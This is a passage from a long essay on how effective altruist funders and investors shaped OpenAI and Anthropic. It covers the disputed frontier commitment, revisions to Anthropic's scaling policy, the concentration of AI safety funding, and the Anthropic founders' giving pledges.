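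However, comparing the grant with later investment understates its importance, because money matters more to a young organisation. A critic on the Forum compared OpenAI's early research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive result, a lab that can afford a hundred draws has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and thirty more draws raise it to 73 percent. A lab that can afford a thousand draws gains almost nothing from thirty more. OpenAI has said that its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so its early finances were closer to the first case. The example doesn't apply if another donor would have given the $30 million instead.

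When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the grant in 2023, Karnofsky rejected the claim that OpenAI had clearly been bad for the world. He agreed that faster progress was harmful in itself because it left less time to prepare. But he thought a different company in OpenAI's place would probably have cared less about the risks, and he valued having taken part in OpenAI's early decisions. The board seat gave a safety-minded funder access to the leadership for about four years. However, nobody has published an example of a decision that Karnofsky changed, so the benefit of the seat remains much harder to assess than the public endorsement.

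To decide between these judgements, one would need OpenAI's accounts and fundraising plans from 2017 to 2019, to see whether it would have replaced the money and how soon. Board minutes could show what Karnofsky argued for and whether he prevailed. Early employees could say whether Open Philanthropy's support influenced their decision to join. Open Philanthropy probably has useful evidence too. In June 2017 Karnofsky said that its staff wrote down measurable predictions with probabilities before each grant and planned to score them a few years later. Open Philanthropy had also promised informal annual reviews of the OpenAI partnership and planned a deeper one at the end of the three years. Those predictions and reviews would show what it expected from its seat on the board and whether it thought those expectations had been met.

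## Early backing for Anthropic and the dispute over frontier models

Dario Amodei, the OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They argued that some dangers of advanced AI would only show up in large models, so a company that put safety first needed to build such models. People in the EA and rationalist communities backed the company with money, advice and labour. Some of them believed it had promised not to push the frontier, meaning it would never release a model better than everyone else's. Anthropic staff have denied that it made such a promise, and nobody has produced a written one.

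### The first investors

In May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first investment round, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI risk. Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser who later became a fierce critic of the company, writes that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest.

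In the announcement, Amodei said the company's goal was to do research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. He expected to focus on research at first. He didn't mention staying behind other companies.

In 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, joined by two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. FTX, which collapsed that November, invested about $500 million, or 86 percent of the second round and 71 percent of the total from both rounds.

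FTX had no formal say in Anthropic because its shares carried no votes, though it had paid about 17 times the $30 million that got Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. This limited the harm Bankman-Fried could do to Anthropic, but it also meant that most of the early money from people close to EA bought no oversight.

Anthropic had other links with the movement. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge, and many early employees considered themselves effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint a majority of the board. By 2025 the trustees included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of a charity that GiveWell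 had long supported. A newcomer deciding whether to support Anthropic would have found that many of the people they might defer to were already involved with it.

### Tallinn's defence and Wei Dai's refusal

In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn said he invested in AI companies "to displace money that doesn't care". By then he thought he had failed to make AI development safer. If he takes a venture capitalist's place in a funding round, the venture capitalist can invest the money in another AI company instead. Displacement can therefore change who has influence over one company, but it does little to reduce the total money going into AI.

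Tallinn gave a fuller defence in 2025, in reply to Ellen. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He had three reasons for it:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have gone to venture capitalists if he had refused.
- He gives more when he is richer.
- The world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI investments do well.

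He admitted that the policy works badly if advanced AI arrives very soon, because he can't easily sell shares in private companies.

He also conceded that the criticism was fair from the standpoint of functional decision theory, by which he loosely meant that people should choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons as they do. A whole community of safety-minded investors might affect a popular company by declining to invest, even though a single investor would not. He had hesitated at the time because he worried that investing would look like approval, and he had discussed this with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Looking back, he didn't think it was obvious that the world would have been better if he had said no.

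Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, has said he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's initial round, which he recalled as valuing the company at $1 billion. By mid-2025 Anthropic was planning a round at a $170 billion valuation. Dai didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that he trusted Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour. He thought Anthropic had invited rationalists and effective altruists largely to gain their implicit endorsement.

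Dai had considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people who cared about safety to hold it to account. But as he remembered the terms, small investors would have held their shares through a separate company whose manager cast all the votes, and this manager wasn't known for worrying about AI risk. Anthropic said such arrangements are common among start-ups. Dai accepted that, but noted that start-ups sometimes pass the votes through to investors, which Anthropic hadn't done.

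Some readers thought his sacrifice was pointless. One said that he could have invested and published his doubts, since his money would have been a trivial share of the total. Another replied that early investors matter far more than later ones, that companies tend to shut critical investors out of future rounds, and that anyone who owns a stake will lose money by supporting strict regulation. He also claimed that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that much of the company's value therefore depended on that endorsement.

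If that claim is true, Tallinn's argument that his money was replaceable leaves out his most valuable contribution. He thought it plausible that investors like him had helped with early recruiting, but he wasn't sure. Anthropic had only around 40 staff at the time of the second round, so somebody could still ask them, but nobody seems to have published an answer.

Dai's refusal had little influence at the time because hardly anyone knew about it. He had formed his view of Amodei from *The Big Blob of Compute*, a private document about Amodei's thinking on AI. Dai felt it would be bad manners to discuss the document in public, and he seems to have first mentioned his refusal in 2023. In the standard model of an information cascade, people at least see every earlier choice, but an engineer deciding whether to apply in 2021 saw only who had invested, not that Dai had read the document and declined.

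### The reaction to Claude 3

The argument about the frontier began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version outperformed competing models. Several LessWrong users were surprised, because they had understood that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier. Others pointed out that Claude 3 was hardly ahead. It clearly beat OpenAI's year-old GPT-4 on one test of difficult science questions, but did little better on most others. It also did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. One critic replied that Anthropic had misled people either way, since it had either pushed the frontier or falsely claimed to.

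The two sides then collected what Anthropic's leaders had said, in public and in private:

| Date | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces that it will build more capable systems and deploy them | No promise to stay behind |
| 2022 | Amodei says on a Future of Life Institute podcast that the company shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' | An intention to stay close to the best models without leading |
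| October 2022 | Amodei discusses his plans with the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who recalls them in 2024 | A policy on releases |
| Date unknown | Amodei talks to Moskovitz | A commitment not to advance the frontier meaningfully |
| March 2023 | Anthropic explains in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it held back the first Claude in 2022 and released it once competitors had narrowed the gap | A practice of not releasing first |
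| April 2023 | Journalists publish parts of a pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicts that whoever trains the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead to catch | An intention to lead |
| 2023 | Amodei tells Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic didn't cause the recent acceleration, but then did a lot "to stay on the frontier" | A change after ChatGPT |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Safety measures as the only stated limit on scaling |

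Gwern gave the most specific account. He recalled that Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only second-best models to the public. It would catch up only after somebody else released something better. This would keep it relevant without speeding up the race. Gwern thought the first two public versions of Claude fitted this policy, since both were weaker than GPT-4.

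Moskovitz's account is less direct, because his statement has since been taken down and is now known through other people's reports. One LessWrong user asked whether Moskovitz spoke with Amodei before or after Anthropic published its scaling policy, and nobody answered. In late 2025 Samin, who had earlier criticised the protest at OpenAI, reported that Singh had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

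Anthropic employees remembered things differently. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2023 and leads a team that tests the company's alignment work, said he had talked regularly to senior staff before joining and had never heard of such a commitment. He had understood that the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models, and to advance capabilities only for safety research. By 2024, he said, Anthropic's rule was clearer. It would write commitments that kept it from adding to catastrophic risk, and scale within them. He attributed the belief in a promise to honest miscommunication and a "game of telephone", in which a message changes as people pass it on.

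A critic then told Hubinger that another employee had confidently described the belief as widespread in 2022. Hubinger had seen that employee's words and thought the critic was misdescribing them. He said people at Anthropic had certainly talked about being careful with releases, but it had always been clear to him that these were general thoughts about strategy. At a later gathering, other employees similarly told the LessWrong user Raemon that they might have been generally trying not to advance the frontier a couple of years earlier, but that this was never an explicit commitment.

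### Promise, impression or misunderstanding

The evidence that Anthropic made a formal promise is weak. Companies normally write such promises down, and the strongest statement in Anthropic's public documents is that it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". One commenter complained that critics were treating this line from a blog post as a solemn vow.

Gwern argued that Anthropic could plan to become uncatchable, as its leaked pitch to investors described, and still keep a promise never to lead. If Anthropic kept its best models to itself, it could stay far ahead of would-be newcomers while letting one established rival release first. Newcomers would give up, knowing that either company could cut its prices or release something it had held back. A critic doubted that anyone raises billions of dollars by telling investors that the company has agreed never to sell a better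 product than its main competitor. That doubt seems reasonable, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic misled its investors, the people who heard the promise, or neither.

Some of what people believed came from misunderstandings passed from person to person. Hubinger recalled hearing the rumour once before Claude 3, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. But such misunderstandings can't explain the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who had both talked to Amodei. Either he told them something close to what they reported, or they both misheard him in the same way.

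It would not be very surprising for two people to misunderstand Amodei in the same way if he had explained his plans to many. Suppose each listener had a 20 percent chance of mistaking a loose intention for a policy. If he had told only two people, the chance that both made the mistake would be 4 percent. If he had told twenty, the chance that at least two did would be 93 percent, and those would be the people who spoke up when Claude 3 came out. Gwern's memory was also about 17 months old by then, and he described it after reading that Moskovitz remembered the same thing.

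Simple mishearing is a less likely explanation because someone who hears "we'll be careful about releases" is unlikely to come away with a distinction between training the best model and releasing it. Anthropic also behaved as Gwern described, by holding back the first Claude in 2022 and releasing it when competitors had come closer. One LessWrong user suggested that until about mid-2022 the company did intend to keep up with the frontier without pushing it, and that it changed its mind around the time ChatGPT made the race much more intense. Amodei's remarks to Patel in 2023 fit this account well.

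Most likely, Amodei described a real strategy to people whose support he wanted, some of them took it for a commitment, and Anthropic later dropped the strategy without telling them. The evidence doesn't show that he meant to deceive anyone. But by March 2024 at the latest, Anthropic's leaders must have known that an important early investor and many supporters believed the company had made a commitment, since its own staff were arguing about it in public. Samin was still asking for an explanation more than a year and a half later. This suggests that, however the impression arose, Anthropic's leaders knowingly left it uncorrected after March 2024.

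Raemon thought that whether the misunderstanding was accidental or deliberate mattered less than people assumed. Raemon considered even an accidental one serious when the company is raising huge sums to build something it considers dangerous, and argued that if Amodei is good at reassuring clever people who have leverage over him while leaving them with a false belief, they should trust their own feeling of reassurance less.

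### What deference contributed

Very few people could have checked what Amodei told Moskovitz or Gwern. Everyone else had to rely on those who heard him, or on people who knew them. Each retelling left out some of the qualifications, so a private remark about strategy could reach a job applicant as a settled fact about the company.

A commenter more sympathetic to Anthropic than most suggested how careful speakers could have prevented this. He said that when people outside the rationalist community describe their plans, listeners should imagine the words "I am kinda making everything up as I go along" in front of every sentence. Supporters would then have had to argue that working for Anthropic was good because its leaders currently felt it would be better not to push the frontier. He thought people would have behaved differently if that had been the only argument available. It may have been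 the accurate argument, but it is a much less persuasive reason to help start a new AI company.

He also thought the critics were unreasonable, and that anyone who had formed strong expectations from a few conversations and a blog post had themselves to blame. Others found this far too generous. They had heard the same thing from several Anthropic employees over several years, and the misunderstanding had always helped the company recruit and win support. They asked for something simple, such as a public statement that the company had changed its mind, or that nobody should treat an employee's spoken assurance as binding.

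Another commenter proposed a middle course between vague intentions and permanent commitments. A company could publish a policy, reserve the right to change it, and promise to announce any change clearly to everyone. This would have solved most of the problem, because people who had deferred to Moskovitz in 2021 would have learned that his information was out of date. It would work only if the company kept its promise to announce changes.

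### Later criticism and the replies

In September 2025 Ellen argued that the community should never have helped start Anthropic. He begins with OpenAI, where Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. By Ellen's figures, the team increased its data 100-fold, the size of its models 1,000-fold and its computing power 10,000-fold over about three years. Several of Anthropic's founders also wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve as they grow. Ellen thinks that their work brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that no safety research they have done since makes up for it.

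Ellen attacks three justifications for this work. The researchers thought others would soon have scaled up language models anyway, but Ellen notes that Google was reluctant to invest heavily until ChatGPT appeared. They hoped to get ahead and then make the best models safe before anyone released them, but OpenAI commercialized GPT-3 sooner than Amodei wanted. They also argued that if AI stood still while chips improved, it would later advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump, but Ellen answers that anyone who wants to race could make the same argument.

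One objection on LessWrong was that if everyone who worries about AI risk stays away from frontier companies, the immediate effect is that people who don't worry about it build the most powerful systems. The commenter argued that any resulting delay would have to be long to justify this, and that safety advocates routinely overvalue small delays. The disagreement depends on how much cautious people at a company change what it does, and Ellen and his critics interpret the record differently.

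An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that Ellen had got many facts wrong, relied on unreliable sources and given a one-sided account. The employee had written down what Anthropic would have to do to make him resign, partly before joining and partly when subjects such as the scaling policy and the trust came up. His list included severely or wilfully violating the scaling policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the trust without a good replacement. The employee still strongly disagreed with Ellen, partly because of information that wasn't public, but didn't have time to answer in detail.

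His willingness to name conditions for leaving is worth something. But readers could not examine the private information and had to decide whether to believe him, as they had with Amodei's assurances. Another user questioned whether the trust was working at all. He said it had the legal power to appoint most of the board, but Anthropic's leaders seemed to have a great deal of influence over whom it chose. Ellen had complained that the trust's appointees were technology executives with no background in safety. The employee answered that the board was full, that the trust had four of a possible five members, and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine.

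Samin's criticism focused on whether Anthropic had kept its word. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic had said it should act as if alignment might turn out to be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary. If alignment did prove that hard, Anthropic would "sound the alarm" and help halt progress. Samin pointed out that Amodei said in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology, and that Anthropic had never explained what finding would make it raise the alarm.

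Samin also examined Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing penalties that could apply before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Samin counted nine requests, of which legislators met five in full, three in part and one not at all. Amodei then wrote to the governor, who vetoed the bill. Supporters welcomed the letter at the time as one of the best developments of the campaign, but Samin noted that Amodei never formally asked the governor in it to sign the bill. Samin accepted that other AI companies behaved much worse over the bill.

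He attributed some of Anthropic's better conduct to pressure from its staff, many of whom share the EA community's views. If he is right, early supporters did influence the company, but through the people who went to work there rather than by investing.

### The argument over ties to effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders faced another dispute about candour in 2025. Daniela Amodei told Wired she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and thought it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organisation.

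A Forum user responded by listing many connections between Anthropic and the movement. Another found the website for Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding to Karnofsky, where the couple had written that they were excited about effective altruism. Several people were uncomfortable with using a wedding page as evidence, and one said that capable candidates had declined leadership jobs in EA because they feared this kind of scrutiny. Others replied that Amodei had chosen to make these statements to a journalist, and that the leaders of such a powerful company should expect scrutiny.

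An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotations misrepresented the company, and he wouldn't have said them himself. But he said a journalist can make almost anyone look bad by searching for their most awkward remarks. He also said that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists.

People are free to stop calling themselves effective altruists, and after FTX many had reason to. Daniela Amodei's remark about terminology may have been true of her in 2025, but it was an evasive answer to a question about Anthropic's connections, since the company's investors, trustees and staff included so many people from the movement. This small matter bears on deference because people who accept a leader's private assurances can judge them by little except how candid the leader is about facts that outsiders can check.

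### The scaling policy and the call to slow down

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safety standards that grew stricter as models became more capable, and pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The policy should have reduced the need to trust private conversations, because someone deciding whether to support the company could read it instead of asking a friend of an investor.

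In March 2024 one LessWrong user predicted a problem with it. Readers would one day think that Anthropic had to pause, and the company would answer that it had never said exactly which safeguards it needed and considered the present ones sufficient. What happened was simpler, because Anthropic changed the text. Samin traced several changes through successive versions:

- The 2023 policy included a commitment to plan Anthropic's finances so that it could afford a pause. Later versions left this out, and their lists of changes didn't mention it.
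- The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to define the tests for each level of danger before it trained models at the level below. Version 2.0 dropped this in October 2024. Anthropic acknowledged the change only in the notes to version 2.1.
- In May 2025, a week before it released the first model to need stricter security, Anthropic narrowed the protection that level required against theft by its own employees.

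Each change may have had a good reason, since nobody had written such a policy before and some of its first rules were bound to be impractical. The unannounced changes are harder to defend, because a public policy helps people avoid deferring only if they can tell when it has changed. For at least one change, the only person to point it out publicly at first was a LessWrong commenter with no connection to Anthropic.

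Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

The argument for this change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Karnofsky had made a similar argument about OpenAI in 2023. Grace's game supports part of it, since holding back in the game is a mistake if the other player builds anyway. But the condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when a pause may matter most. If three companies are within a few months of one another, none has a significant lead, so none would have to stop, even though a close race gives them all more reason to cut corners.

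After the change, a LessWrong user brought up the employee who had promised to resign if Anthropic wilfully violated the policy. The user guessed that the employee didn't count version 3.0 as a violation, presumably because Anthropic had followed its own amendment procedure. The user then asked what would count as one if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. The same question applies to everyone who had supported Anthropic because of the pledge. This time they had relied on a published document, but they still couldn't tell from it what the company would do under pressure.

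In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to contribute to its own improvement across the industry. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Outside evaluators could give companies the mutual reassurance that Grace's players need to avoid a race. They could also let people outside the companies check claims they once had to accept on the word of Amodei's acquaintances. But using evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to on its own, and Amodei didn't promise that the company would slow down if the others refused.

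## How dependence on a few funders affects what organisations do and say

Outside evaluators can check an AI company properly only if they can displease it without suffering serious consequences. The same is true of researchers and campaigners who might criticise a company or a funder, and many of them depend on very few donors. In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy. Many organisations got about 80 percent of their budgets from that source. Todd called this "an extreme degree of centralisation".

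Very few people decide where this money goes. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had three grant investigators on its technical AI safety team. The team evaluated over $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator, up from $40 million in 2024. Longview Philanthropy, which also advises large donors, had six people working on AI grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient thought there were probably 30 to 60 serious evaluators of AI safety grants worldwide.

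Todd's estimate is nearly two years old, and Coefficient now raises more from other donors. But a donor who follows Coefficient's advice adds money without adding a separate judgement about how to spend it. Coefficient's share of funding decisions may therefore have fallen less than Good Ventures' share of the money.

### How a funder's view can come to look like a consensus

Critics of this arrangement say that applicants guess what the funder wants, propose projects to match, and avoid disagreeing with the funder in public. Newcomers, they say, then mistake the funder's view for the considered opinion of the field, as Hoffman had predicted after the OpenAI grant.

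A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 groups want to work on AI safety and are evenly divided over the funder's strategy. The funder funds 60 percent of the groups that agree with it and 20 percent of those that don't, so 30 of its grantees agree and 10 disagree. If half of those 10 stay quiet about their doubts, a newcomer hears 30 groups in favour and 5 against, or 86 percent agreement. Nobody has changed their mind, and the funder has only backed the work it considers best.

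The evidence that applicants tailor their proposals is anecdotal. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a Forum post about the money people expected from Anthropic, quotes a warning from April 2022, when FTX was giving freely, by someone who had seen people boast online of winning grants by pretending to care about a cause. A philanthropic adviser has described a subtler habit, in which a charity that mainly wants to reduce chickens' suffering presents its project to a climate donor as climate work. The adviser also quoted a foundation employee who found that people agreed with him more and laughed harder at his jokes once he had money to give away. Karnofsky had made a similar joke in 2018.

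The shortage of evaluators also leaves applicants guessing what funders want. Tyler John, who used to work at Coefficient, said he regularly saw it reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough, because too few people had time to evaluate them. An applicant who is rejected may not know whether the idea was bad or the staff were busy, so the safest next proposal is one that resembles something the funder has already supported.

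Funders can also gather people who agree with them without asking anyone to conform. In TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？*, a Chinese-language interview from November 2026, the technology journalist Afra said that EA-funded institutions give young researchers money without directing their work much or asking them to change their beliefs. Yet Afra had watched many clever people come to share the institutions' worries after talking to their staff every day. Afra had also come across traditional Washington think tanks that struggled to hire AI policy analysts because the best candidates had gone to organisations with EA money. If that is typical, funding changes opinion mostly through whom people work with, and grantees may be sincere when they agree with their funder.

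### Fear of criticising funders

Some people hold back criticism for fear of losing funding. RobertM (2023) wrote in *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* that after he moved to Berkeley to work on LessWrong, he kept hearing that people were reluctant to voice disagreements. Many feared annoying an important funder by criticising ideas it supported or questioning its honesty. He based this on conversations rather than a survey.

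RobertM thought people overestimated the risk of losing funding for their criticism. Even where the risk was real, he argued, they should speak publicly and accept the loss, because other funders can't notice that someone is punishing accurate criticism unless the criticism is public. He wanted the community to support people who lost funding this way, perhaps with prizes for early critics who had turned out to be right. He then criticised EA career fairs for inviting AI hardware companies.

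He also admitted that he could risk being brave because, as an experienced software engineer, he expected to find another job in industry if every funder he cared about turned against him. Many others in the community couldn't count on finding other work.

If a public criticism carries a 5 percent chance of losing a grant, an organisation that gets 20 percent of its budget from that funder risks a bad year, while an organisation that gets 80 percent risks closing. The second organisation's director might sensibly stay quiet even though the danger is small, so a funder that never punishes anybody can still have grantees that avoid public criticism.

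A reader of the post had once put such fears down to social anxiety. The reader then applied to a central longtermist organisation, which turned them down because they weren't convinced by longtermism. The reader had no complaint about how the organisation treated them, but concluded that the fears were more justified than they had thought. An organisation can reasonably prefer people who share its purpose. However, the reader had set out their doubts about longtermism in an essay that the *EA Handbook* later included as its critical reading on the subject, so one of the movement's main organisations rejected someone for doubts that the movement was recommending newcomers read about.

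The best-known account of such pressure came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk*, published in December 2021, criticised the field for relying on a narrow set of values and methods. They wrote on the Forum that senior scholars had privately warned them that people who criticised central figures could lose EA funding. They also said they had lost friends and collaborators in arguments over publishing the paper. They didn't know whether the warnings were justified. Their account is good evidence that some senior scholars feared funders would retaliate, but it doesn't show that any funder did.

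People can also remain afraid of a funder who has lost power. One commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* admitted that they had avoided insulting Sam Bankman-Fried even after FTX collapsed, in case he regained his influence.

However, Todd published his complaint about centralisation even though 80,000 Hours has received much of its money from Good Ventures. This was fairly safe, since Good Ventures makes the same complaint. A better test would be to count the grantees who have publicly called one of Good Ventures' main strategies a mistake and kept their grants. To find out whether grantees' silence misleads newcomers, researchers would also have to collect grantees' opinions anonymously and compare them with what the same people publish.

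### What Good Ventures stopped funding

According to Todd, in 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences) and organisations linked to the rationalist community, including LessWrong and MIRI. He also listed many think tanks outside the United States, which didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder.

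These groups have little in common, but their losses show how vulnerable a subject is when one donor pays for most of the work on it. A student who looked for work on digital sentience afterwards would have found fewer jobs and might have concluded that researchers considered the subject unimportant, when the reason was a foundation's decision about how to spend its own money. The losses don't show that Good Ventures was punishing critics.

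Law and reputation also limit what funders support. As a private foundation, Good Ventures cannot fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. One of Longview's funds looks for projects with "legible" theories of impact that will appeal to a wide range of donors. Each restriction makes sense for the funder, but a field that depends on such funders will have plenty of technical research and respectable policy work but little money for anything controversial.

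In October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, Coefficient published an appeal for more AI safety funders. In it, Coefficient acknowledged its large share of the funding and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported. Coefficient also estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, because Good Ventures is badly placed to fund them.

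Coefficient is openly admitting that the largest donor leaves some of the best projects to others, and is inviting other donors to follow its recommendations. Donors who do so can pay for things Good Ventures can't, but they won't correct for what Coefficient itself overlooks.

Coefficient's other reply is that it lacked staff. In its review of 2024, it said it had increased its spending on technical safety too slowly, partly because it had trouble hiring qualified senior people. According to Hazell, when the team tripled in size, its grants grew almost in proportion and did about as much good per dollar as before. On this account, good proposals failed because nobody had time to read them, not because of what the funder thought of the applicants' views. But both explanations can be true, since a busy evaluator can approve a familiar kind of project more quickly than an unfamiliar one.

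In July 2026, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL. By then people expected a much larger source of money.

### The Anthropic pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer valued the pledges at about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion in total. This was based on Forbes's estimate that each founder held about 1.8 percent of Anthropic, which had just raised money at a valuation of $380 billion.

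That figure soon went out of date. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang), which appeared when the company published its prospectus on 26 October. The founders' stock was worth about $99 billion at the latest private price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). On 18 November Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the pledges at $112 billion at $83 a share.

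| Date in 2026 | Valuation of Anthropic | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| February, private funding round | $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| October, at the latest private price | $965 billion (May) | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November, public offering | About $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |

The pledges grew more slowly than the valuation because the founders' shares came to about 9 percent of the company at the offering price, compared with the 12.6 percent that Forbes's estimate implied. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, which would make the pledges worth about $118 billion. By comparison, Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

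Besides the founders, Anthropic itself and its employees are sources of money. Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged another $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion by matching their gifts, at $95 a share.

Much of this money may arrive late or never. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody can enforce them. The founders also haven't settled the timing or the recipients. David Callahan, who edits *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, although he expected the founders to follow through eventually. Not all of the money will go to AI safety, since many employees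 may prefer global health, animal welfare or political campaigns.

The founders will also keep running the company. A special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anyone who takes their money while evaluating Anthropic will be judging a company that the donor still controls.

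Thousands of new donors could make the field less centralised if they decided for themselves where to give, but many probably won't. The adviser who described the chicken charity talked to Anthropic employees and found that most would rather choose a fund manager they trusted than evaluate charities themselves, since they already work very long hours. The adviser therefore asked charities to stop pitching to employees one by one. A critic replied that there are few funds, that those for AI seem to coordinate heavily, and that sending most donations through them would concentrate power in a few dozen people.

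Busy donors have good reason to defer to the funds, but if the funds think alike, thousands of new donors will add very little independent judgement.

### The argument that this money will capture the overseers

In March 2026 a writer on the EA Forum argued that Anthropic's money could weaken the oversight of Anthropic without anyone intending it. The writer called this "Moloch", the rationalists' name for a bad outcome that results from everybody making sensible choices. Effective altruists made AI safety a priority, and some of them joined AI companies. Anthropic's success made many of them rich. They will give money through advisers and funds that the movement built, and some of it will go to the organisations that evaluate their employer.

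Dependence on a few funders can matter even if no donor threatens anyone. Employees who sincerely believe in Anthropic's approach will tend to give more to evaluations and research that fit it, and less to groups that want the company to stop. The writer compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. The arrangement is unsound even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute may depend too heavily on the company's money to report an unfavourable result. In the writer's view, capture begins when an organisation loses the capacity to publish findings that would hurt its funders, even if it has no such findings yet.

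The writer thought the weakest step in the argument was the one from many separate donations to capture. Anthropic has thousands of employees, some of whom dislike its decisions and may support its critics. The argument requires only that employees agree enough to shift the overall balance of donations. A commenter thought hiring made such agreement more likely, because people who join Anthropic mostly believe in its approach already. Another commenter rejected the comparison with Moloch because it suggests that Anthropic is trapped, when it has chosen to do what it does.

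The writer made three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share, more than 40 percent, of the funding of AI safety non-profits.
- Organisations that recommend binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

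The writer would concede the argument if the field got more than half of its money from outside the industry and its findings had led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The writer deserves credit for making predictions, but these would not settle much. Suppose the rest of the field spends $500 million a year, roughly what one Forum commenter guessed for AI safety as a whole. Anthropic's founders would then supply 40 percent of the total by giving $333 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of their pledges. That could easily happen whether or not anyone's judgement suffers. Campaigners for binding limits might grow slowly because donors sincerely think them ineffective. And if METR grows slowly because it turns money down, its slow growth would be a result of its independence rather than a sign that it had lost it. A better test would be whether evaluators with Anthropic donors publish fewer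 damaging findings about Anthropic than evaluators without them.

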